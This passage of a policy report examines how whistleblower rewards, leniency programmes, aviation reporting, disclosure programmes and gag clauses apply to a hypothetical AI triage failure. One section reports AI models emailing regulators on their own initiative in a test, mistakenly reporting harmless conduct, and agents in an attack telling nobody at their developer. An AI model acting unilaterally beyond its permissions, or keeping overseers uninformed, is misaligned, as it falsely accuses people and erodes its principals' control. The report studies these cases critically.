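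Paying insiders can also encourage them to wait until the wrongdoing grows, because a larger fine means a larger reward. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in 2025. It also reduced four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Reducing such awards makes more sense than refusing them, since the people who know most about an incident are often partly responsible for it. Beri and Baker add that a reward should always be smaller than the fine. Otherwise an employee and a company could break the law together, collect the reward and split the profit.

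Companies also fear losing trade secrets, which can be worth billions to an AI developer. This fear is a better argument for confidential reports to a regulator with secure systems than for silence. Since 2016, American law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But that protection doesn't clearly extend to reports of dangers that break no law. Public warnings are harder to justify because nobody can take them back, but the whistleblower can often leave out the technical details. For example, someone could warn that triage software underrates internal bleeding without publishing its code.

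People may also become less candid at work. Engineers who think any blunt message could reach a regulator may stop writing down their doubts, leaving later investigators with fewer records. This is hard to test because unwritten messages leave no trace. Companies can reduce the risk by dealing with problems before anyone feels the need to report them externally, and the SEC encourages this by sometimes paying more to people who also used their employer's internal channel. Without an official channel, some insiders will go to journalists, as the people who told Reuters about the German wiki did.

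### AI models that report wrongdoing

AI models that work inside companies read emails, logs and spreadsheets, so they may come across evidence of wrongdoing too. In a test Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the model found faked trial data at a fictional drug company and emailed American regulators without asking anyone. The testers had given it an email tool and told it to act boldly on its values. Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, staged a range of such scenarios and found that some families of models reported far more often than others. Models also reported more often when told to act morally and less often when given a more complex task.

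The argument for letting models report to outsiders without authorisation is that a model has no career to lose and can see records that no outsider can. But models can judge badly. In another Anthropic experiment, some tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean. Someone could also plant forged documents to trigger a report against a rival. With a billion conversations a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce 1,000 false accusations daily, and companies might respond by keeping models away from their most revealing records. Anthropic's published principles for Claude practically rule out unauthorised reports to outsiders for now. It would be safer for a model to stop work and alert a person the deployer has named in advance, with a copy of the alert in a log that a regulator can audit. Developers would still have to train models to use such a channel, since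 none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack told anyone at OpenAI what was happening.

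## Offering leniency or immunity for reporting

Whistleblower laws protect people who expose their employer. A regulator can also encourage an organisation to report itself by reducing its penalty if it does. Competition authorities have long used such leniency against cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. Every member gains from silence, and customers rarely know that they are overpaying.

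### How leniency breaks up a cartel

From 1999 to 2006 a group of airlines ran a cartel in air freight. Lufthansa, a member, revealed the cartel to the authorities and received full immunity from fines. The fines on the cartel eventually came to €776 million, according to Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Private Damage Claims on Cartel Activity*.

Under most such programmes, only the first company to confess gets full immunity. Each cartel member therefore has to worry that a partner will confess first, escape punishment and leave the others to face the penalties. This gives even a company that would prefer silence a reason to confess quickly. If everyone who confessed got the same relief, each member could wait for another to confess and still receive it.

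Leniency can also work on an offender who has no partner to fear. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) describes an authority that examines people at random and fines those who have caused harm. If the chance of an examination is 10% and the fine is $1 million, an offender who keeps quiet pays $100,000 on average. The authority can therefore get offenders to confess by fining those who do slightly less than $100,000. Causing harm still costs people nearly as much on average, so they have almost as much reason to avoid it. But the authority saves money because it doesn't have to examine those who confess. If 300 of 1,000 hospitals had broken a rule and all 300 confessed, a 10% inspection rate would mean 70 inspections instead of 100.

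The fine for those who confess has to fall with the chance of detection. If an offence carries a fine of $1 million and the chance of detection is 1%, the authority can fine someone who confesses only $10,000, which the public may reasonably see as an insult. Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution*, pointed out that lower fines encourage cartel members to confess but also make it less risky to join a cartel. They concluded that leniency is most useful to an authority that lacks the resources to catch cartels by itself.

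### Leniency in the triage case

In the triage example, a firm does better by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below D/C, where D is its loss from disclosing now and C is its loss if somebody exposes it later. For the developer, that threshold was 10/25, or 0.4. If leniency halves its loss from disclosing to 5, the threshold falls to 0.2. That is also the assumed chance of exposure by outsiders, so 5 is the loss that Kaplow and Shavell's rule would set for disclosing. Without leniency, the developer needed to see a 25% chance that the hospital would report before it was worth reporting first, but with leniency any chance is enough.

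Suppose the hospital can also have its loss halved, from 4 to 2, but only if it reports before the developer does. Its average loss from staying silent is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, so it should report even if it is sure that the developer won't. The developer can no longer keep it quiet by offering a discount. To keep the secret, the developer would accept a loss of at most 5 and the hospital at most 2, which makes 7 in total, but together they lose 7.4 on average by staying silent, even before they pay the family anything.

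Together, the developer and the hospital may do much worse than if they had trusted each other. If the developer reports first and the hospital has stayed silent, they lose 5 + 12 = 17 in total.

This assumes that the regulator can halve the loss. Much of the developer's loss of 10 may be lawsuits and lost customers, which a regulator can't waive. If fines make up only 2 of the 10, full immunity lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.32, and the developer still stays silent. Leniency, like a reward paid out of fines, is of little use where the law imposes no serious penalty.

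### Testing leniency on students and cartels

Nobody can count undetected cartels, so it is hard to tell whether leniency prevents them or merely produces confessions. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) therefore created cartels in a laboratory for *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*. They recruited 390 people in Stockholm and Rome and paired them to play companies that each set a price every round. Each player earned 100 points if both charged the competitive price and 180 if both charged the most profitable joint price. A player who secretly undercut the joint price could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20.

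Two players formed a cartel whenever both agreed to discuss prices. In most versions of the game, an undetected cartel had a 10% chance of being discovered in each round, and if it was, each player was fined 200 points. Players could also report the cartel, either secretly before they saw their partner's price or openly afterwards. Under leniency, a player who reported alone paid no fine. In the reward version, that player also received the partner's fine.

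| | No law | Fines only | Fines and leniency | Fines and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a pair without a cartel formed one in a round | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Share of pairs in a cartel, on average | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Chance that a member reported an existing cartel in a round | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |

Leniency more than halved the share of pairs in a cartel. Players mostly used leniency to betray a partner safely, and 70% of those who undercut the agreed price under leniency also secretly reported the cartel. These betrayals discouraged pairs from colluding again. With fines alone, nearly 40% of convicted pairs immediately formed a new cartel, but under leniency convicted pairs did not.

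But the cartels that formed under leniency were more stable than those formed with no law at all, and average prices were no lower. Only rewards brought prices down to the competitive level. For AI incidents, this suggests that leniency could reduce the number of cover-ups but still leave a core of partners who trust each other completely and continue to stay silent. Some players also reported out of spite. With fines alone, 29% of players whose partner had cheated them reported the cartel, even though they had to pay the fine too.

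A follow-up experiment is more encouraging for incidents that outsiders can't see. In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (2014), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues found that a high fine combined with immunity for the first reporter strongly deterred cartels even when outside detection was impossible, because players feared that others would report them. Without leniency, the chance of detection mattered more.

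Experiments with students playing for about €25 are weak evidence of how executives with lawyers behave, so evidence from real cartels matters too. The United States had offered leniency for years with little effect before it revised its programme in 1993. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied every indictment and information (a formal charge filed without a grand jury) that American cartel prosecutors issued over 20 years. He reasoned that discoveries should jump at first if leniency exposes existing cartels, and should later fall if it also deters new ones, because fewer cartels would be left to find. The data fitted this pattern.

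His method depends on a model of how cartels form and collapse, and something else may have changed around 1993. A similar study by Brenner, which Bigoni and colleagues cite, found no significant increase in deterrence after the EU introduced leniency in 1996. One possible reason is that the early European programme left companies less certain of what they would get for confessing, which a firm needs to know before deciding whether to end a profitable silence.

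### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

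In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, began inviting people to report such near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could ground them, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which had expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

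The report form has a strip with the sender's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts may use to call the sender with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it to the sender, keeping no copy. Before adding a report to a public database, they remove the names of people and airlines and make details such as the date less specific. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert whoever can fix it.

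FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports to punish the people who sent them, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, the pilot can produce the stamped strip and avoid a fine or suspension. This protection has several conditions:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It involved no crime or accident and raised no doubt about the pilot's competence.
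- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the past five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the event, or of learning about it.

The FAA can still record the violation. The strip works like insurance, because sending a report is almost no burden to the pilot and reduces the loss if someone else exposes the mistake. This protection probably also skews the reports towards events that others witnessed, since a pilot who suspects that a controller noticed the error has more reason to report it than one who is sure nobody did.

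Both pilots in a cockpit can send a form and receive the same protection, so they have no reason to race each other to report. NASA wants to know what went wrong, whereas a competition authority is seeking evidence against the other members of a cartel. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

The public gives up quite a lot for these reports. Passengers can't find out which airline nearly hit a mountain, and some careless pilots escape punishment. NASA doesn't verify most of what it receives, and the number of reports can't show how common a mistake is. Still, it would be hard to argue that these losses outweigh a warning that could have saved Flight 514.

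Removing names from reports would work less well for AI than for aviation. An airline crew can describe a misleading runway approach without identifying themselves, and other airlines can still use the warning. A warning about triage software is of little use to other hospitals unless it names the product, and there may be only a handful of developers. A confidential system for hospitals could withhold the names of the hospital, staff and patient but would have to name the software and its version. The developer would then get much less protection than the hospital and might discourage its customers from reporting.

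### Confessions to minor violations

Leniency can produce many confessions that reveal little of importance. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered reduced fines to companies that find and report their own violations. One part of an EPA fine takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule, and the other, the "gravity" part, punishes the company. The EPA waives the whole gravity part if the company discovered the violation through systematic audits, reported it within 21 days without prompting, corrected it within 60 days and cooperated throughout. If the company meets every condition except the systematic audits, the EPA reduces the gravity part by 75%. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify.

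By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 sites, and the EPA considered this a success. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared about 3,400 self-reported violations from 1994 to 1999 with more than 20,000 that the EPA had handled through its normal enforcement.

| | Self-reported | Normal enforcement |
|---|---|---|
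| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 in agency cases, $527,236 in court cases |

One telephone company, GTE, accounted for 600 of the self-reported violations. Most were failures to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. That information could help a fire crew, but the EPA learned little from it about hidden pollution.

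The way the EPA calculates fines may explain part of the pattern. Suppose a factory saved a lot of money by not replacing a filter, so that the gravity part is only 60% of a $100,000 fine. Confessing would cost it $40,000. If the EPA has a 10% chance of finding the violation anyway, silence costs $10,000 on average, so the factory says nothing. In general, confession pays only if

gravity share of the fine > 1 − chance of detection

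With a 10% chance of detection, the gravity part would have to exceed 90% of the fine for reporting to lower a company's expected fine. It was 98% in GTE's case, because the company had saved very little by not filling in forms. The threshold doesn't depend on the total size of the fine, so raising all fines by the same proportion would not have persuaded serious polluters to report.

Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation properly, because they had a breakdown of the fine in only a few cases. They also suggest that paperwork errors may be easier to find, and that some companies may confess to trivial violations to seem cooperative and discourage an inspection. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) raises a similar worry about companies that collude in several markets. In its model, a company may form "sacrificial" cartels in less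 valuable products and confess to them, to make convictions less likely in its more valuable ones.

The developer of the triage software could likewise report a dozen late updates and missing log entries, earn a reputation for openness, and say nothing about internal bleeding. A regulator can check for this by comparing the severity of reported incidents with the severity of those found in its own random audits. If the audits keep finding injuries while companies report only paperwork problems, the leniency is too small to get serious incidents reported.

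### Serious harm and the right to sue

Both NASA's system and the EPA's policy exclude the worst cases, but cartel leniency can give full immunity to a company that has overcharged customers for years. The case for excluding serious harm is that people who have lost a child or a home should not have to watch the culprit go unpunished, and that a company expecting forgiveness may be less careful. But exclusion also removes the incentive to report the incidents it is most important to know about.

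Aviation can exclude accidents from its protection for reporting because airlines can't hide a crash and investigators will examine it anyway. But a death in an emergency department can look like the natural result of an illness. If AI regulators copied the aviation rule, the hospital could get protection for reporting that a patient had waited too long and survived, but not for reporting that one had died. It would be better to let serious harm qualify for a reduced fine if the hospital or developer tells the family what happened and preserves the records. Deliberate harm and faults that the company already knew about but didn't fix should not qualify.

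Forgiving a fine doesn't by itself stop injured parties from suing. After Lufthansa escaped a fine for the air freight cartel, the German railway company Deutsche Bahn sued for €1.76 billion in damages, more than twice the total of the cartel's fines. A company that expects such a lawsuit may decide that immunity from fines isn't worth having.

Bodnar and colleagues tested this with a laboratory game in which three companies could form a cartel, report it and then face claims from customers. The prospect of damages made people less willing to form cartels. It also seemed to make existing cartels more stable, because fewer members reported them, although the fall in reporting was not statistically significant. Overall, there were still fewer cartels. In an extra version, the first company to report was fully protected from damages while the others remained liable. This kept the deterrent effect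 without discouraging reports.

Lawmakers have tried several compromises. American law lets victims of a cartel claim three times their loss, but a company that qualifies for leniency owes only the loss itself. In the EU, such a company is normally liable only to its own direct and indirect customers, though it may have to pay other victims if the other cartel members can't. Hungary went further in 2009 and made the company pay only if the other members could not.

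The Hungarian rule suits the triage case fairly well, because the family keeps its whole claim. If the hospital reports first, the family collects from the developer and turns to the hospital only if the developer can't pay. This could be unfair when the party that reported was mostly to blame, so a court might shift only part of the cost to the other party. But when one company both built and ran the system, there is nobody else to pay, so protecting that company from lawsuits in exchange for its report would leave the injured person without compensation.

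### Protected reports about AI

Several researchers have proposed reporting systems for AI that borrow from aviation and other fields. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compare 11 existing systems and recommend a safe harbour for organisations that report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent. They would limit compulsory reports to a narrow set of severe events, at least initially, and invite voluntary reports of everything else. They also suggest offering something in return for reports, such as technical support or combined data from the whole industry. The data could appeal to a small hospital that wants to know whether others have had the same problem.

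*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also calls for both compulsory and voluntary reporting, with a separate channel for the public and an independent agency to investigate major incidents. Dixon and Frase note that voluntary reporting in healthcare has left gaps and produced data that researchers can't compare.

So far AI has nothing comparable to the NASA system. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone but gives them no formal legal protection. In October 2024 MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, launched a scheme for organisations to share anonymised accounts of AI incidents. In July 2025 the White House recommended a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, but a triage error is a safety failure, not an attack. American hospitals can already send legally protected reports to patient safety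 organisations, so those organisations might be the easiest place to begin.

Reporting is also less attractive if it brings protection from only one authority. The triage failure might break rules on medical devices, patient records and consumer protection, each with its own regulator. FREE Policy Briefs discusses the same problem for companies that have committed both corruption and other crimes, and proposes a single office where a company can report everything at once and receive all the leniency it is entitled to. Without something like this, a hospital's lawyers will probably advise it to say nothing until they know how every agency would respond.

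### Safe harbours for outside researchers

Outside researchers can find flaws in a model before the flaws cause an incident, but many AI companies' terms of use forbid attempts to make a model misbehave. A researcher who tries anyway may lose access to the model or, in the United States, be sued under laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protection.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow normal rules for disclosing flaws. They also asked companies not to suspend these researchers' accounts. Losing an account can interrupt a study even if the company never sues. The paper also suggested that independent reviewers could help decide who qualified for these protections.

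*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) expands this scheme with a standard form for reporting flaws, rules of conduct for researchers and a central body to pass reports to everyone affected. The central body matters because one flaw often appears in several companies' models, and a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others' users exposed.

Governments and companies have adopted parts of this, though the US Copyright Office declined in October 2024 to recommend an exemption from copyright law for this kind of research. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes that reward outsiders for finding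 security flaws, published a standard safe harbour that companies can adopt for AI research.

These promises help most with models that anyone can use. A researcher can ask a public chatbot thousands of questions, but outsiders can't use hospital triage software, and a safe harbour doesn't give them access. Finding a flaw also doesn't prove that it has hurt anyone, but the discovery can still make a joint concealment harder to keep up. Once researchers have shown that the software underrates internal bleeding, the hospital's board, staff and insurer all have reason to look through old cases.

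### Who would race whom

Members of a cartel usually hold similar evidence, such as emails about prices, so any one of them can expose the rest. A developer and a deployer, however, hold different evidence. The hospital knows what happened to the patient and whether a nurse overrode the ranking. The developer knows how it tested the software, what changed in the latest version and whether other hospitals have complained.

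The hospital will usually see the harm first, so it would often be the first to report. If only the first to report got leniency, the developer would then have no reason to hand over the records that explain the error. A better rule would give the fullest relief to whoever reports first and a smaller reduction in penalties to the other if it supplies evidence that the regulator doesn't already have. The EU similarly gives smaller reductions to cartel members that cooperate later.

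Each party may also rush to get its version in first. A hospital that reports within a day may blame the software before it has checked what the nurse typed. Competition authorities let a company reserve its place in the queue while it gathers evidence, and an AI regulator could do the same for perhaps 30 days. The regulator should also withdraw leniency from anyone who leaves out or alters records, and it can often discover this by comparing the two parties' accounts.

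A confidentiality clause in the software contract can prevent a race to report, and so can a term that lets the developer switch off the software after a complaint. The law would have to void such terms where they apply to reports to a regulator.

A developer is also in a weaker position than a hospital because it has many customers. If five hospitals have seen the same fault, any of them could report it, and the developer can't easily pay them all to keep quiet. The regulator should let each hospital earn leniency for its own incident, since otherwise four of the five would gain nothing by coming forward and the regulator would hear about only one patient. But the developer should get only one chance to report the fault first, not a new chance with each hospital's incident.

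When the same company develops and deploys an agent, no other party is competing with it to report first. OpenAI was in this position with most of the agents that outsiders traced to it in 2026. The company might still accept a lower penalty in exchange for a prompt report, but only if it thinks its own staff or outsiders, such as readers of an old German wiki, might expose it first.

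## Telling injured patients about medical errors

Leniency works best on parties who fear that someone else will confess first. A hospital that injures a patient by mistake has less reason to fear this, because often only its own staff know about the error. Since 2001, some hospitals have instead tried to make disclosure less expensive by telling patients about errors and offering compensation before anyone sues.

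### Why an error can suit everyone as a secret

The clinician who made the mistake fears blame from colleagues and a complaint to the licensing board. In the United States, the clinician may also face a lasting entry in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments that hospitals check before hiring. The hospital fears a lawsuit over an injury that the patient might otherwise attribute to illness. Its insurer wants to close the claim permanently for a known amount. The patient may not know that anyone made a mistake, and one who finds out may prefer a quick payment to years in court. A public dispute could also expose the patient's medical history.

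Surveys suggest that hospitals disclose fewer than half of the errors that patients know about. *Views of Practicing Physicians and the Public on Medical Errors* (Blendon, DesRoches and colleagues, 2002) found that 42% of the American public and 35% of doctors had experienced an error in their own care or a relative's. Only about a third of them said that the health professionals involved had told them about the error or apologised. In *Disclosure of Hospital Adverse Events* (López, Weissman and colleagues, 2009), Massachusetts hospital patients reported 845 injuries from their care. Staff had disclosed 40% of these injuries and were less likely to disclose the preventable ones.

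Patients can mistake an unavoidable complication for an error, which would make hospitals look more secretive than they are. But these surveys also leave out errors that patients never knew about, which by definition were not disclosed. The true share of errors disclosed is probably below 40%, especially since chart reviews show that staff often fail to record injuries.

Even doctors who intend to be honest may not tell a patient that an error occurred. For *Choosing Your Words Carefully* (2006), Gallagher, Garbutt and colleagues gave American and Canadian doctors descriptions of serious errors and asked what they would tell the patient. Of these doctors, 56% chose wording that mentioned the injury but not the error, and 42% would have said outright that an error had occurred. The share who would have named the error was 51% when the patient could easily have noticed it and 32% when the patient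 probably couldn't have.

### What settlements forbid

William Sage of the University of Texas at Austin and his colleagues (2015) studied what patients had agreed to keep quiet about in malpractice settlements. They read agreements that the University of Texas System, which insures its own 6,000 or so doctors, made in three periods between 2001 and 2012. The system closed 715 malpractice claims in those periods and paid 150 settlements, with a median payment of $100,000. The researchers excluded 20 cases with outside defendants and six minor dental injuries. Of the remaining 124 agreements, 110 (89%) contained a nondisclosure clause, according to MDedge's *Malpractice settlement details often hidden, safety effects unsure*.

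| What the clause forbade people to reveal or do | Share of the 110 agreements |
|---|---|
| Reveal the amount and terms | 100% |
| Reveal that there was a settlement | 55.5% |
| Reveal the facts of the claim | 46.4% |
| Complain to the Texas Medical Board or another regulator | 26.4% |
| Disparage the doctors or hospital | 2.7% |

Only ten of the clauses also bound the doctors and hospitals. The wording varied widely, with lengths from 23 to 385 words, so the university probably had no considered policy on what needed to be secret.

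The clauses became stricter after Texas capped damages for pain and suffering in 2003. Agreements from 2009 to 2012 were more likely to forbid disclosing the facts and complaining to regulators. The cap may have left patients with less to bargain with, but the study can't establish that. It also covers only one health system and doesn't show how many patients wanted secrecy themselves.

Some of these terms do much more harm than others. In a commentary on the study, the law professor Michelle Mello and the lawyer Jeffrey Catalano argued that a settlement should never restrict complaints to regulators, because patients shouldn't have to choose between compensation and protecting other people. They also thought it was hard to justify stopping patients from describing what happened if they don't name the hospital or staff, according to Stanford Law School's *SLS Professor Questions Secrecy of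 Some Medical Malpractice Settlements*. They would leave other terms, such as secrecy about the amount, open to negotiation. That seems right, because future patients would learn very little about the danger from the size of a payment.

Families' freedom to talk matters even when an official record exists. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How nondisclosure agreements stifle reporting about unsafe care* describes a boy named Jackson, whom hospital staff left without oxygen for more than 20 minutes during a sleep study. The state health department had investigated and its records were public, but a reporter would hardly have known to ask for them if Jackson's parents and their lawyer had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

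### Where the law limits these terms

Since 1 January 2007, California has forbidden doctors to settle a dispute on terms that stop the patient from complaining to the state medical board or cooperating with it, or that require the patient to withdraw a complaint (Medical Board of California, 2013). Such terms are void (Justia's *2023 California Code*, 2023), and a doctor who includes one can face discipline. The state later extended the ban to other licensed professionals, such as nurses and pharmacists (California Healthline's *Law Banning Settlement Gag Clauses Takes Effect in Jan*).

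*Pappas v. Chang*, a California appeal summarised by the law firm Horvitz & Levy, shows how a settlement can discourage a complaint without forbidding it. A doctor and a patient had agreed on a payment of $100,000, of which the doctor's insurer paid $29,999.99 and the doctor paid the rest. California requires malpractice insurers to report settlements above $30,000 to the medical board, and the insurer's share was just under that amount. The patient argued that the confidentiality clause in the doctor's final offer was illegal, but the court upheld the clause because it didn't expressly forbid her to contact the board. One judge agreed with the result but wrote that the payment scheme and an earlier version of the clause were designed to keep the malpractice from the board.

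A patient who reads a broad promise of silence may not realise that the law still allows them to talk to regulators. A safer rule would require every settlement to say so in plain words.

In response to Sage's findings, the University of Texas stopped restricting complaints to regulators, but this is one institution's policy, not a state law. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act goes further than California's ban in one respect, by voiding any agreement that conceals a "public hazard", such as a product that has injured someone and is likely to injure others. It could apply to faulty hospital software as well as to a doctor's mistake.

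### Disclosure with an offer of payment

A communication-and-resolution programme tries to give patients what they would otherwise have to sue for. Suppose that the patient whom the triage software sent to the back of the queue survived, but needed a major operation that earlier treatment would have avoided. The hospital would take these steps:

1. It finds the error, perhaps because a surgeon reports the delay or the family complains.
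2. Within a day or so, someone senior tells the patient what the hospital knows and what it is still trying to find out.
3. Staff with clinical training investigate and bring the results back to the patient.
4. If the care was at fault, the hospital says so and apologises.
5. It offers compensation without waiting for a lawsuit.
6. It corrects the cause, for example by having nurses check the software's rankings of patients with low blood pressure.

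If the investigation finds no error, the hospital explains its finding and defends itself against any claim. This keeps the compensation offers affordable, since a hospital that paid everyone who was unhappy would soon abandon the programme.

The University of Michigan Health System started such a programme in July 2001 and had fully integrated it into its safety work by February 2003. *Liability Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) used 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007 to compare the periods before and after the change. In the figures below, the "after" period starts in 2001 or 2003, depending on the measure.

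| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

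Nearly all of the reliable improvement was a drop in lawsuits. Claims that never became lawsuits also fell, but the decrease was small enough that chance could explain it.

Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison group, so they couldn't prove that the programme caused the change. Michigan had restricted malpractice lawsuits in 1994, and claims across the state fell from 2000 to 2007. But the health system's own forecasters had expected its claims rate to stay about level, and the actual rate was more than 25% lower. Total costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% below the forecast. The health system's own forecast is weaker evidence than a comparison with similar hospitals, but it makes it less likely that the whole improvement would have happened without the programme.

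A later study of patients with digestive diseases has the same weakness. Medical Economics reports 38 claims before a disclosure programme and 28 after it, although nearly two-thirds of the 650,855 patient encounters came afterwards. The rate fell from about 16 claims per 100,000 encounters to about seven.

Paid claims may have dropped because the Michigan hospitals weren't disclosing every error, and patients who didn't know about an error didn't ask for compensation. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but offer others. Care may have become safer, some patients may have wanted only an honest explanation, and the health system had stopped paying weak claims just to close them. The health system's data can't separate these explanations, partly because nobody recorded whether the patient or the hospital had started each claim.

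Internal error reports rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. Critics could reasonably have feared the opposite, that nurses would stop reporting errors once they knew that patients might hear about them. Reports were already rising before the programme began, so it can't account for the whole increase.

Doctors had an unusual reason to cooperate. The health system employed nearly all of them, insured them through its own company and usually settled claims in its own name, so their names seldom reached the National Practitioner Data Bank. Keeping doctors' names out of the data bank removes much of their motive for silence, but also makes it harder for a future employer to spot a doctor who keeps making mistakes.

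*Outcomes in Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason for Optimism About Communication-and-Resolution Programs* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) covers four hospitals. They paid only when substandard care had caused significant harm, and 91% of the events they handled from 2013 to 2015 didn't qualify. The median payment was $75,000, and only 5% of all the events led to a claim or lawsuit. This study had no comparison group either, and some patients may have sued after the study ended.

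A follow-up, *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2018), did compare the same four hospitals with similar ones that had no programme. Trends in new claims and legal costs were better at some of the four, other measures didn't clearly change, and none of the hospitals did worse. These results are much less impressive than the Michigan figures, but they are probably closer to what another hospital should expect. For a hospital that is afraid to tell patients about errors, it is enough to know that doing so didn't cost more.

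*Breaking the Silence*, a survey of Saudi nurses, cites some contrary research on a 2002 Pennsylvania law that was meant to increase disclosure. Claims over disclosed errors there settled for much more than claims over undisclosed ones, although the number of claims per 1,000 admissions didn't change. The highest payments were for severe injuries, so hospitals may simply have been more likely to disclose errors when the injury was too serious to hide.

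### Why protecting apologies isn't enough

Most American states have passed apology laws, which cost less than a full programme and prevent a patient who sues from using the doctor's apology as evidence. Many of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy ("I'm sorry this happened"), not admissions of fault. Legislators hoped that more doctors would apologise and fewer patients would sue.

*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) compared doctors in states with and without apology laws, using eight years of claims from a national insurer that covered 90% of American doctors in one specialty. The laws made a lawsuit more likely and raised the average payment for doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery, but made no substantial difference for surgeons.

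The likely explanation is that patients also learn from an apology that they have something to sue over. A patient who wakes up from an operation with a damaged nerve already suspects the surgeon, but one whose doctor misread a blood test may suspect nothing until the doctor apologizes. An apology law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient can still hire an expert to establish the error from the medical records.

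The findings on apology laws and the Michigan programme therefore don't really contradict each other. Both give the patient a reason to seek compensation, but only the programme provides a way to get it without suing. The programme also includes an investigation, which an apology law doesn't require. The comparison is imperfect because McMichael and colleagues studied thousands of doctors under state laws, while Kachalia's team studied one committed institution. A hospital that copied the Michigan apology without offering compensation would probably get results closer to those of the apology laws.

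In the triage example, the hospital lost 4 million if it disclosed the incident and 12 million if somebody exposed it later, so silence had the lower expected loss while the chance of exposure was below 0.33. If early compensation reduced the loss from disclosure to 2.2 million, that threshold would fall to about 0.18. With the assumed 0.2 chance of exposure, the hospital would then do slightly better by telling the patient.

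These programmes can still leave everyone else uninformed. A patient who has had an explanation, an apology and a fair payment has little reason to contact a regulator, and may sign a nondisclosure agreement. Sage and his colleagues recommended that hospitals with such programmes also review their nondisclosure agreements. California law addresses part of the problem. According to PocketLaw, organisations that run early-intervention or patient safety programmes there can't use them to stop patients from complaining to the medical board.

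### England's duty of candour

In England, the law has imposed a "duty of candour" on National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, since November 2014, and on other health and social care providers since 2015. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024) sets out how it works. The duty applies to an unintended or unexpected event during care that, in a health professional's reasonable opinion, caused or might cause death or at least moderate harm. The provider must tell the patient or family in person, apologise, explain what it knows and will look into, offer support, and follow up in writing.

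The duty to tell injured patients about errors falls on the organisation, so a doctor like Stephen Bolsin at Bristol does not have to speak to families alone. But it begins only once a professional judges the harm serious enough, so people with a motive to stay silent decide whether it applies.

The evidence on compliance is weak, and none of it is encouraging. The government asked for views in 2024 and received 261 responses. Only 23% of those who answered thought that providers correctly complied with the duty.

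| Who answered | Agreed that providers comply |
|---|---|
| Health and care professionals | 39% |
| Organisations | 31% |
| Patients and service users | 4% |
| Family members | 0% |

People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and the department warns that the results can't be generalised. The professionals' answer is the most informative because they had the most reason to defend the system, and fewer than half did. Some respondents described a "tick-box exercise" of template letters, and others said that managers hadn't supported staff who wanted to be open. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the NHS, has also found cases of avoidable death in which hospitals didn't follow the duty.

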